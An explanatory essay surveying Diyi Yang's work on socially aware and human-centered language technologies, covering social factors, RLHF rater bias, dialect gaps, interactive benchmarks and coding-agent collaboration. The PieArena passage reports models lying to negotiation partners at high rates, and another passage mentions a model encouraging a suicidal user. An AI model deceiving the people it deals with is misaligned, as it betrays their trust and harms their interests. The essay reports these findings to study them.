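# Diyi Yang's case for socially aware and human-centered language technologies

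## Diyi Yang's work and the ideas the call grew from

Diyi Yang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on language technology, the software that translates, searches, answers questions and converses in human language. Since 2021 she has argued, alone and with others, that this software fails people because its makers focus on the content of a text and give too little attention to who produced it, for whom, in what situation and for what purpose. At first the argument was mainly that systems perform worse when they ignore the social side of language, because they make avoidable mistakes. It now also concerns safety and, under the names "socially aware" and "human-centered", covers how developers should collect data for AI models and train, test and release them.

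Yang earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to Innovators Under 35, an award program for young researchers, she began a master's degree there in 2013 and finished a PhD in 2019. She taught at Georgia Tech until September 2022, when she joined Stanford as an assistant professor. Stanford University's profile page *Diyi Yang* still lists her at that rank. She leads the Social and Language Technologies Lab. In Stanford University's *Diyi Yang on language, computers, and societal impact*, she traced her interest partly to moving from Shanghai to Pittsburgh, which taught her that language is more than words and grammar. The research funder Schmidt Sciences lists her under its Science of Trustworthy AI program in its profile *Diyi Yang*.

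She belongs to two research groups at Stanford, one that builds language systems and one that studies how people use computers. The second group has shaped how she judges language systems. In *Podcast episode* (2022), Yang told her colleague Chris Potts about a system that recommended content and caregivers to people in an online network for cancer survivors. Accuracy and click-through rates, the usual measures for a recommender, turned out to be a small part of the problem. The team also had to weigh cost, speed, fairness and the treatment of new users. She concluded that researchers should start from a problem people have rather than look for one that suits their algorithm.

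### Five terms

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyze and produce human language. Machine translation, search engines and chatbots use it.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most LLMs are then trained further to follow instructions. The best-known chatbots run on LLMs.

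Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of that further training. People rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) on the rankings, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The raters' judgments thus stand in for "human preferences" at large, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey Yang wrote with students. Often a client or project manager decides which values the raters should apply.

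A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers run several models on the same items and compare the scores, which takes little effort and makes progress easy to see. The score covers only the situations that the benchmark's makers thought to include.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. Its researchers run experiments with users, interview them and involve them in design. According to Yang, NLP researchers care more about answers and agreement among the people who label data, while HCI researchers care more about what users need and think.

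### The seven social factors

Yang first set out the idea at length in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (2021), written with Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University in Milan. They argued that NLP relies on a simplification, treating language as information and neglecting that people use it to get things done with other people. They compare this with economics before the 1970s, when economists assumed that everyone acts rationally on all the available information. That assumption made the mathematics tractable and served many purposes, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman then showed how regularly people depart from it. NLP's simplification has been productive too, but Hovy and Yang argue that it breaks down wherever a speaker says one thing and means another, as in sarcasm, irony, deception and much ordinary politeness.

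The framework draws on two older theories. Michael Halliday's systemic functional linguistics studies language through its functions in social settings. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally expect one another to be truthful, as informative as the occasion requires, relevant and clear. Speakers can openly break these expectations, which Grice called maxims, and a listener who notices looks for a second meaning that would make sense of the breach. "Take your time, I love waiting for you" is plainly untrue, so the listener infers sarcasm. The conversational systems of 2021 tended to treat every input as if the speaker were obeying all the maxims, so they missed sarcasm like this.

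Hovy and Yang derive seven social factors from these theories and order them roughly by complexity. The *speaker* factor covers characteristics of the person using the language, such as age, gender, ethnicity, class, dialect, personality and style. Translation software can erase these, making a message from a 20-year-old German woman read as if a 75-year-old American man had written it. The *receiver* factor covers the audience, which may be one familiar person or a public that the speaker can only imagine. Someone who explains Newton's celestial mechanics to a child who asks where the sun goes at night has misjudged the receiver. *Social relation* is the tie or distance between speaker and receiver, such as kinship, friendship, rivalry or rank. A slur can pass as a joke between close friends, so a filter that checks only the word will get such cases wrong.

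*Context* is the setting, which includes the language, medium, occasion and topic. Saying that you have never smuggled live animals in your underwear is alarming out of nowhere, but sensible if someone has just asked about a parrot. *Social norms* are the informal rules about what people do and what others think they should do. A eulogy of two short, accurate sentences would follow Grice's maxims but offend the mourners. *Culture and ideology* covers the customs, beliefs and values of a community. North Americans say "please" even to close friends, which can sound awkward or rude in Arabic-speaking cultures. The *communicative goal* is what the speaker wants to do, whether that is to inform, persuade, negotiate, comfort or just chat.

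When one colleague asks another "Have you eaten?" at noon in an American office, it is probably an invitation, and a good reply is "Not yet, shall we go?" Each row below changes one factor in this example, though changing one often changes another. Hovy and Yang note that the factors overlap.

| Factor changed | New situation | Likely meaning | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A colleague's small child is asking | The child is hungry | "No. Are you hungry?" |
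| Receiver | The person addressed has diabetes and looks pale | A check on their health | "No, could you get me some juice?" |
| Social relation | The asker is the person's mother, on the phone | Affection and some worry | "Yes, I had soup. How are you?" |
| Context | The colleagues are in a hospital, and one is about to have an anesthetic | A check that the patient has fasted | The exact time of the last meal |
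| Social norms | One is a guest in the other's home, where good manners require refusing a first offer | An offer of food | "I'm fine, thank you," even from a hungry guest |
| Culture and ideology | Both are older Mandarin speakers who meet in the street | A greeting | "Yes, and you?", whatever the truth |
| Communicative goal | The asker wants someone to watch the front desk | A request for cover | "Yes, go ahead, I'll stay here." |

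A polite yes, regardless of the facts, suits the greeting but would cause confusion or worse in the hospital. A system can get this wrong because it hasn't learned that some Mandarin speakers greet each other like this, or because it has learned this but has no information about who is asking. More training text can fix the first problem but does much less for the second, because social context, as Hovy and Yang point out, almost always lies outside the text.

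In their 2021 paper, Hovy and Yang list the failures of language models from the generation of BERT and GPT-3, which came before today's chatbots, so the list may not fully apply to current systems. As evidence that social information helps, they cite a 2020 study in which data on who was friends with whom improved hate-speech detection by up to 5%, and other studies in which facts about the speaker helped systems judge the sentiment of a text. These results are good reason to think that social information helps on particular tasks, but they do not establish that neglect of social factors is *the* reason NLP fell short of human ability.

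Hovy and Yang acknowledge that using the factors can also put people's privacy at risk, because a system can only take account of a speaker's age, ethnicity or friendships if someone has collected that information. The field lacked a good way to tell whether a model had learned a social factor or had only scored slightly higher on a test.

### Six questions from 2021

Yang told Potts that the work with Hovy had left her with questions she could not answer, and that she wrote them up as a two-page letter to a journal to start a discussion. Yang, in *6 Questions for Socially Aware Language Technologies*, asks:

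1. *Is theory necessary in the age of data?* Yang leans towards yes. Researchers who want to measure politeness or humor need to define it first, and linguistics and psychology offer definitions. Data can correct theory in turn, since many older theories came from speakers of a few European languages in a narrow social class.
2. *Are benchmarks the right way to go?* One fixed collection of texts cannot represent a social situation that varies with the people in it. Yang suggests "living" benchmarks that contributors keep extending. She is no opponent of benchmarks, and her group has released several, but she wondered aloud to Potts whether researchers should push annotators to agree when their disagreement might be the interesting result.
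3. *Should social NLP models passively learn or proactively experience the world?* A model that learns from stored text picks up associations and adapts poorly to new situations, whereas people learn by acting and getting feedback. Potts put the obvious worry to her: a system that adapts to people could also learn to manipulate them. Yang agreed that there were dangers, said designers would have to control which actions they reward, and called the idea very early-stage.
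4. *Should the model and evaluation stay the same?* Social data are scarce and subjective, and they go out of date. GPT-3, in the role of Steve Jobs, answered a question about its whereabouts by placing itself at Apple's headquarters. Scoring against one correct answer also breaks down when the right output depends on who is talking to whom, yet in counseling a wrong output can do real harm.
5. *How can social NLP be responsible and reproducible?* The two aims pull against each other. Other researchers need the data to build on a result, and even anonymized data may contain clues to people's identity. Attackers can also extract names and phone numbers from a trained model.
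6. *Does Social NLP speak English?* Most research covers 10 to 20 languages out of thousands, with English far ahead. Dialects of English suffer as well: a 2016 study found that standard language tools did much worse on African American English.

Yang's group soon had evidence on the last question. She told Potts that while building hate-speech detectors, she and her students noticed that the detectors were strongly biased against certain dialects and labeled harmless posts as abusive. They then built VALUE, a test that uses grammatical rules to rewrite the items of GLUE, a widely used English benchmark, into African American English. Six people from an Atlanta organization that trains and hires data workers took part in design sessions, and native speakers checked the rewritten sentences. Existing models did markedly worse on the new items, and adapting the models did not close the gap.

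Yang acknowledged that the rules handle grammar but leave out much of meaning and usage, and that speakers found some of the sentences awkward, or like something only their grandparents would say. Some of the drop may reflect these unnatural sentences rather than the dialect as people speak it. The work also didn't produce an easy fix for the original problem, since removing certain words from consideration reduced the disparity in detecting hate speech but not in detecting abusive or offensive language.

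Most of the six questions also appear in Yang, Hovy and colleagues' *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2024), which discusses social science theory, tests beyond static benchmarks, learning through interaction, new metrics, and languages other than English. It covers the fifth question only in part, with a short passage on privacy and misuse and nothing on reproducibility. The survey by Ziems and colleagues has sections on benchmarks and other forms of evaluation, privacy and consent, and multilingual models.

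The later texts, in order of their first appearance, are:

- CS 329X, a course at Stanford University: spring 2023, then every autumn from 2024 to 2026
- *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, a position paper with Hovy, David Jurgens and Barbara Plank: preprint 2024, journal version in *Computational Linguistics*, June 2025
- *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey: May 2026

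## The argument for socially aware language technologies

In 2021 Hovy and Yang described what language systems miss. In *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2024), written with David Jurgens of the University of Michigan and Barbara Plank of LMU Munich, they argued that this gap lies behind many of the field's best-known problems. The paper starts from familiar complaints about language models. Models pick up stereotypes from their training text and serve some groups of people much better than others. Some have given appalling replies, such as encouraging a suicidal user to die.

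Yang and colleagues trace these faults to a lack of what they call social awareness. The systems, and often the people who build them, take too little account of the communities, cultures and situations in which people use language. Yang and colleagues argue that better scores on ordinary language tasks won't fix this, because a system can do many of those tasks with no knowledge beyond the text. For example, it can judge whether one sentence follows from another without knowing who wrote either. They conclude that researchers have to pursue social awareness deliberately, with tasks that require it, measures that detect it and a recognized subfield devoted to it.

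Yang and colleagues support this with an observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988, that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as logic, and badly at what people find easy. They think his paradox applies especially to movement and social awareness. They say the founders of AI assumed that a human-like machine would have social abilities, but later researchers drifted towards problems they could solve, mostly about information. Since LLMs now handle those problems well and movement matters little to NLP, they see social awareness as the next hard problem. This argument works as a suggestion about where to look, but it is weak as a prediction, because fluent conversation was also easy for people and hard for machines until developers trained models on enough text.

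### Three layers and four neighbors

Yang and colleagues describe social awareness as three nested layers. The innermost layer consists of the seven *social factors* from 2021. For example, an older patient who doesn't like to make a fuss may tell a clinic's chatbot that serious chest pain is "a bit of a twinge", and the chatbot should allow for that understatement.

The layer around the core is *social interaction*, the exchange between users, systems and other people, including trust, expectations and differences of power. The same patient may come to trust the chatbot so much that they stop mentioning symptoms to the nurse. The outer layer is *social implication*, the effect on society. If the clinic then closes its telephone line, patients who can't type lose access to advice. Yang and colleagues assign part of the responsibility for this layer to the models, which they say should be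 able to reason about the effects of their own outputs. They regard training a model to refuse harmful requests as a first step.

They also distinguish their proposal from four neighboring kinds of work:

- Personalization fits a system to one individual. Social awareness concerns groups and settings, and doesn't require complete knowledge of a user.
- Computational social science uses computers to study society. Socially aware NLP uses knowledge of society to improve language tools.
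- Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Socially aware NLP puts more weight on how people interact and on adapting to different settings.
- Human-centered NLP designs and tests systems around users' needs. Socially aware NLP puts the emphasis on norms, culture and effects on society.

The last two distinctions are slight. Yang and colleagues list perspective-taking among the abilities of a socially aware system, and they acknowledge that human-centered NLP shares their concern with fairness and privacy.

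### From preprint to journal

The preprint names four considerations for building such systems. Developers need data from diverse communities, including dialect speakers and vulnerable groups such as older adults or people with cognitive impairments. They should account for context and how an interaction unfolds instead of relying on standalone multiple-choice questions. They should also attend to fairness, transparency and privacy, and keep updating their models because norms change.

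The paper then sets out six areas of work: defining tasks, detecting social signals, building systems that show social awareness, evaluating them, deploying them, and studying their effects on people and society. Yang and colleagues thought evaluation and deployment were still at an early stage.

Yang and colleagues kept the core argument in the journal version of June 2025 but changed the title to *Socially Aware Language Technologies: Perspectives and Practices*. The new abstract describes the missing awareness in terms of the three layers, whereas the preprint's listed "factors, context, and implications".

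Yang and colleagues admit in the preprint that they offer no empirical evidence, such as performance comparisons, and no specific technical methods. Support for the argument therefore has to come from other researchers' studies, many of which came after the paper.

### One cause or several?

If stereotyped translations, poor results for dialect speakers and dangerous replies all came from a lack of social awareness, they should tend to improve together, and fixing one should help with the others. The preprint contains no test of this. Much of the research since then suggests that these faults are fairly independent.

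Different failures need different remedies. A model that does badly on a dialect may need more text from speakers of that dialect, while one that encourages a suicidal user needs training in how to respond, even if it already recognizes the danger. Yang's group saw this on a small scale when a remedy for dialect bias in hate-speech detection didn't carry over to detecting abusive language.

Tests also show that a model can be good at one social skill and poor at another. The benchmark *NICE* (2026) divides social intelligence into 4 categories, 11 dimensions and 34 facets, because a single overall score doesn't show which ability has failed. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models negotiate a job offer. Pairs of Gemini 3 Pro and pairs of Grok-4 both reached deals with more total benefit than pairs of business students did. But an automated judge found a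 lie rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with single digits or low double digits for models from xAI, the maker of Grok.

Yang and colleagues' definition requires "emotional intelligence, social intelligence, cultural competence, or perspective-taking". Because of the "or", quite different systems could qualify or fall short. As a diagnosis of models, then, "lack of social awareness" seems to name a group of faults more than it explains them.

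The claim is more convincing when applied to researchers. If developers choose their tasks, data and measures with little thought for the people involved, they can produce every fault on the list. Each fault can have a different immediate cause, so the faults need not increase or decrease together. Yang and colleagues do include designers among those who need more awareness, and a new subfield is a sensible response to a problem the field has neglected. But this version of the claim gives developers much less guidance on what to change in a particular model.

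### Do models still lack social awareness?

The evidence that Yang and colleagues cited in 2024 is now out of date. They took SocKET, a 2023 benchmark of social knowledge that Jurgens helped to build, as a sign that many systems lacked even simpler aspects of social awareness. They also cited a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others on theory of mind in LLMs, and concluded from it that giving models tests designed for people rests on a flawed premise. Newer models have since outscored people on several written tests.

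Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Some items require identifying what a person in a short story is feeling, and others the best way to handle a situation, such as a colleague in tears ten minutes before a meeting. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

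The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favors the models. Experts or psychological theory determined the right answers, so knowing the textbook view helps, and some of the items are freely available online. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new test items that were about as difficult for 467 human participants as the originals. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios had no close match among the original ones.

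Models also predict social norms well, at least American ones. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans each rated how appropriate the behavior was in 50 of the cases. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any participant did, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of participants.

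Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the people had different tasks. The models had to predict the average, while the people gave their own judgment, so anyone with an unusual opinion would score badly. Some of the models' errors were also strange. GPT-4.5 put waving to a friend in one's own room at 3 out of 9, while people put it at nearly 8.

Three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), then looked beyond the United States in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 cases, and the researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter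 about a given behavior. The correlation between their estimates and the survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about norms that involve vulgarity. Using the local language helped only a little. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were close to their predictions for the United States.

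GPT-5 beat nearly all Americans at predicting American norms but was a poor guide to how other societies differ. This is good evidence for Yang's point about culture, though Eriksson and colleagues note that the prompts may have failed to bring out knowledge the model has. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models also overestimated how much people punish and intervene over broken norms, and their answers varied less than human ones.

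### Right answers and their causes

In reply to LLMs' high scores on psychological tests, Yang and colleagues argue that matching answers from a person and an LLM may "arise from very different causes". The person's answer results from the complex inner workings that the test is meant to probe, whereas the LLM generates likely words.

If low scores show that models lack social awareness but high scores never count against that claim, no written test could refute it. Some asymmetry is reasonable, since failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one. But a difference in causes matters to a user only if it leads to different behavior somewhere. To find out whether it does, researchers need tests in which the model has to interact with someone, which Yang and colleagues call for.

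The best support for their reply comes from an experiment on persuasion. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had persuaders try to convince a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The partner knew only some of the facts, and the persuader had to reveal enough to make that proposal attractive without revealing so much that the partner preferred another. In one condition the persuader could see what the partner knew and valued, while in the other the persuader had to ask or infer it.

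In the first experiment, the partner was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and changed its choice only when new facts gave it reason to. OpenAI's model o3 excelled when it was shown the partner's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to find them out. People did moderately well in both conditions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from an earlier version of the task, in which people did 11% better than o1-preview when they had to discover the partner's preferences.

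With human partners, o3 instead outdid the human persuaders, and its advantage was statistically significant when it could see the partner's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues think it relied on rhetoric, which works on people but not on the program. So the same outcome did have a different cause, and only an interactive test showed this. But o3 is a 2025 model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

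Other interactive results give less support to the view that models lack social ability. In the job-offer negotiation, Zhu and colleagues found that pairs of trained business students achieved 87% of the maximum total benefit on average, while pairs of GPT-5 achieved 96%. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, which rose to 90% when the researchers added modules that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. With these additions, no model did significantly worse than the students. This suggests that some models have social ability but don't use it unless something prompts them to. Yang and colleagues had suspected this in 2024, when they wrote that models represent social factors internally but don't appear to draw on them.

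Even a live negotiation can be a misleading test, because agents may reach a good deal without understanding each other. *Mind or Message?* (2026) points out that a transcript alone can't show whether an agent has kept track of what its partner wants. Few studies check this against real people. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 113 works and found only 9 whose main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or experimenter. Only 2 of those compared the response with an explicit forecast of it.

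### Two coding agents on one job

A widely reported interactive test from Yang's own group pairs AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), with Yang as last author, contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two features that can work together but affect overlapping code. Two agents each add one feature to their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two results and run the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

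Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent working alone. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts over who edited which lines but did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents divided up the lines neatly but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failures and attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26%.

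In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026), Yang concluded that social intelligence, not coding skill, is the key bottleneck for AI collaboration. A later version of the study strengthens part of that claim. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10, so splitting the work does not explain the agents' failures. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together. But the later version also lists trouble with version control, the software programmers use to combine their changes, and that trouble is at least partly technical.

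In May, CooperBench (2026) published further runs on the same benchmark, apparently with GPT-5.5, that show a much smaller gap. One agent passed 56% of the tasks, and two agents with a shared version-control system passed 51%. When one of the two acted as lead and they shared a task list and notes, the pair passed 61%. The set-up differs from the January study, so the improvement may not come from the model. Most of the remaining failures happened because the combined code would not run. *TeamBench* (2026) reports that teams of agents help on tasks where a single agent struggles and do worse than a single agent on tasks it already performs well.

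The lead contributed mainly by merging both pieces of work and testing the result. People also rely on leads and task lists, so the agents' need for them hardly proves a social deficit. Still, the human pairs did far better under the original constraints, which fits Yang's diagnosis. The May results fit it less well, because the developers closed the gap by reorganizing the work, without first making the agents more socially capable.

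## The course and survey on human-centered language models

Developers could in principle build a socially aware system on their own, from good theory and good data. A human-centered approach also requires them to involve the people who will use the system or be affected by it, from the choice of task through release and maintenance. In their 2026 survey, Ziems and colleagues treat this involvement as the defining feature of human-centered work, and contrast it with the more common practice of considering users' general needs at one or two points in the process.

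In a May 2023 interview with Stanford University, Yang named six stages of model development: task formulation, data collection, data processing, model training, model evaluation and deployment. Using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example, she said a human-centered developer would ask whose preferences the model is learning, and which cultures and groups of users those people represent. The developer would also ask which preferences to use when users' preferences conflict, and who has the final say. Yang didn't answer these questions, and said she and her students probably had more questions than solutions.

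Developers who use RLHF settle these matters in practice even if they never discuss them. Many preference datasets, according to Ziems and colleagues, assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer A, its fitted score is higher by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The score doesn't show whether the other 30% came mostly from one country or age group. Further training favors A for everyone, so whoever recruited the raters has in effect decided the conflict.

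The survey's main worked example is an exercise coach. Matthew Jörke and others began by interviewing health experts and likely users, whereas the usual approach would be to collect data on users and train a model to give them personalized advice. The experts said that a good coach stays "in the passenger seat" and helps clients find their own goals, so the team built GPTCoach, a chatbot that asks questions and avoids unsolicited advice. Careful prompting was enough to produce this behavior, with no extra training. Trained experts later read the transcripts and judged that over 93% of the chatbot's conversational moves were neutral or fitted motivational interviewing, the counseling method it was meant to follow.

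The team then put the coach into an app called Bloom and ran a four-week randomized trial with 54 people. Those who had the LLM coach used the app five times as much as those who had a version without it, but the two groups were about equally active. People with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Ziems and colleagues consider these changes in attitude the most important outcome. A health official who wanted people to move more would probably be disappointed, although a trial this small and short could easily miss a modest effect. Because the trial compared an LLM coach with no LLM coach, it also can't show whether a human-centered process produces a better coach than an ordinary process does.

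### CS 329X from 2023 to 2026

Yang teaches this approach in CS 329X, which began in spring 2023 under the title Human-Centered NLP. In that year's opening lecture, *Human-Centered NLP*, she showed students ChatGPT's definition of the term, which described systems "attuned to the needs and preferences of human users" and designed with their ethical and social implications in mind. She then asked what the right definition would be if this one was wrong.

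Yang's definition in *Intro to Human Centered LLMs*, the opening lecture of fall 2025, kept much of ChatGPT's wording. She defined the work as building systems that "prioritize human needs, preferences and experiences", again with attention to ethics and society, so that the systems are trustworthy and beneficial. Neither definition requires anyone outside the development team to take part. A company could satisfy both by studying its users closely, whereas the survey's definition calls for giving users a role.

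Both lectures also used the motto "Corrective, Preventive, Not Reactive". It seems to mean that developers should fix known faults and prevent likely ones without waiting for a scandal.

The 2023 lecture gave examples for several of the stages. For SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, paid workers read a paragraph and wrote questions that tended to repeat its words, so a model could do well by matching words. Google's Natural Questions started from what people had typed into its search engine, which is closer to what they want to know. On evaluation, Yang described a system that answered questions about pictures. Asked what a moustache was made of, it replied "banana", and it gave the same reply to the single word "What?" An accuracy score alone would not reveal this shortcut. On deployment, she pointed out that a translation system may have to choose a gender that the original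 sentence doesn't specify. Training can't supply the missing fact, so the interface has to handle the ambiguity.

The 2023 syllabus included interpretability, trust and data curation. By fall 2024, Yang had renamed the course Human-Centered LLMs, according to a Stanford University course list. By fall 2025, the second half of the course covered culture and values, anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human), AI companions, privacy, and the future of work. The fall 2026 schedule includes sessions on human-agent collaboration, work, companions, and safety and privacy, plus a guest lecture on overreliance and sycophancy.

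The course's topics have changed along with the products. Most of the failures Yang discussed in 2023 involved a system that misread or misjudged someone, such as a speech recognizer that did badly on African American English. Several 2026 sessions cover what happens to people who talk to a system for months or let it act for them. Culture had its own lecture in 2025 but appears in no session title in 2026. It may come up under other headings, but making it less prominent is odd, because the fact that models handle differences in norms between societies poorly is some of the better evidence for Yang's original diagnosis.

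### The May 2026 survey

The survey began in the course in fall 2024, when each pair of students drafted a subsection as coursework. Caleb Ziems and Dora Zhao later rewrote most of the text. Yang planned the original structure and supervised the survey, which has more than 50 co-authors.

Ziems and colleagues argue that human concerns belong in the whole process of making a model, and that developers too often leave them to "a cursory post-training stage" such as RLHF. Early choices limit what later training can do. For example, developers commonly filter web text for quality, some by checking how closely each page resembles Wikipedia. This filtering tends to remove minority dialects and less common languages, and filters based on Wikipedia and similar text also favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. If a community's way of speaking hardly appears in the training text, instructions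 to the finished model can only partly restore it.

The survey divides the people concerned into four groups:

- *Data workers* label text, rank answers and check for harmful material, which can be distressing work. Ziems and colleagues also include everyone whose online writing ends up in the training text, usually without their knowledge.
- *Model developers* choose the data, training goals and tests, and their own values influence these choices.
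- *End users* deal with the model directly but have little control over its design.
- *Indirect stakeholders* feel the effects of a model they may never use.

An LLM that helps physicians write clinical notes, for example, has indirect stakeholders. The physician is the user, but the notes are about the patient, and relatives, insurers and hospital administrators may also depend on them. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that a list of indirect stakeholders could go on indefinitely and that no formula can rank them. They suggest asking who has little say in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in ways nobody intended.

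On data, they recommend that developers record where text came from and how they filtered it, get consent before collecting personal material, and give communities ongoing oversight of data about them. Open recruitment isn't enough to get a fair range of people. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset for training chatbots, but 89.1% of them identified as male and their median age was 26.

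They favor pluralistic alignment, which means training or steering models to reflect differing values instead of one averaged set. It has three forms. Suppose someone asks whether adult children should look after their aging parents at home. Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents all the reasonable views. Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers from the perspective of a particular culture or user. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each view in proportion to how common it is in some population, so a view held by 70% of people appears in about 70% of answers.

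Each form has drawbacks. Steerable models may repeat people's existing beliefs back to them, and a model that reflects public opinion may crowd out minority views. Some indigenous communities don't want their opinions in AI training data at all. Personalization has a similar problem, because people don't always ask for what they would choose on reflection. For example, a student who keeps requesting direct answers may prefer to learn the subject.

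Ziems and colleagues want developers to evaluate people's experience of using a model and its effects on society, as well as its outputs. They recommend testing people and models together, on realistic work and over longer periods, since a new tool can seem better than it is. They cite a study in which none of 20 benchmark datasets, on its own, strongly predicted how well audio models did in live interaction. They also cite a 2026 study of 200 employees at an American technology company, where LLMs led people to take on more tasks and carry a heavier mental load without reducing their hours, which a test of how fast someone finishes one task would miss.

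Most of these recommendations are sensible, but the list is very long, and the survey gives developers little help in deciding which matter most. Its central claim would be more useful if developers knew at which stage particular problems arise.

### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), a study from Yang's group, addressed that question for one set of problems. It compared nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. After the initial training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, and then preference tuning, by RLHF or a similar method. In the study, "alignment" means both steps together.

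Ryan and colleagues tested models on American, Indian and Nigerian English using transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of each dialect. They gave each model the hints that came before the right guess and asked it to name the secret word. The original Mistral model got about 8% right in every dialect. OpenChat, a version of Mistral produced by supervised fine-tuning, improved by 36 percentage points on American English, 28 on Nigerian and 20 on Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning added little to the gap.

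The Mistral model improved for speakers of all three dialects, but most for Americans. The small gap at the start may be misleading, because a model that gets only 8% of the words right has little room to do worse on one dialect than another. Some of the later gap may therefore reflect differences that were already there.

Results for other languages were more encouraging. On reading comprehension in nine languages, most models improved in most languages and none got significantly worse. On a harder task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, two of the four chat models improved in most languages, but another, Zephyr, got worse in six of the nine. The training data probably explain the difference. About 13% of the fine-tuning examples for Tülu, one of the models that improved, were in languages other than English, although its makers meant to build an English assistant. Zephyr's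 examples were 99.9% English. All four chat models got worse at the harder task in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 opinion-poll questions with the public's answers in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. After alignment, it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its lean towards American opinion also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanian opinion and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese opinion, but hardly changed relative to German or Australian opinion.

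They also examined the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling. It scored answers to "Where are you from?" higher when the assistant claimed to come from a rich English-speaking country than when it named a country in Africa or the Middle East. Across 554 questions about countries, the reward model's rankings closely matched those of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Yang used the "Where are you from?" result in the 2025 opening lecture as an example of what goes wrong when LLMs aren't human-centered. The example is weaker than it looks because Ryan and colleagues found that the chatbot hadn't learned the reward model's preferences. Its rankings of countries stayed close to those of the original Mistral model, probably because such questions rarely came up in preference tuning.

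The study provides some good evidence for the survey's argument about the whole process. The dialect gap appeared mainly in supervised fine-tuning, and the views about countries came from the initial training, so a developer who looked only at the preference raters would have missed both. But Ryan and colleagues used models that others had already trained, so they couldn't change one factor at a time to establish causes.

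The models are also small and now old. Later work suggests that size alone won't solve the problem. Ziems and colleagues report a 2025 study, led by William Held, in which larger models widened the gap between some varieties of English even when the amount of training data stayed the same. Eriksson and colleagues found that recent models still default to American norms. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning still creates a dialect gap in the models people use today.

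### Which tasks workers want to hand over

In task formulation, the first of Yang's six stages, developers decide what to build. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), with Yang as last author, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they would like an AI agent to do. Between January and May 2025, each worker gave a short spoken interview, considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over the task completely. The study covered 844 tasks that people do on a computer, and 52 AI experts separately rated how well current agents could do them.

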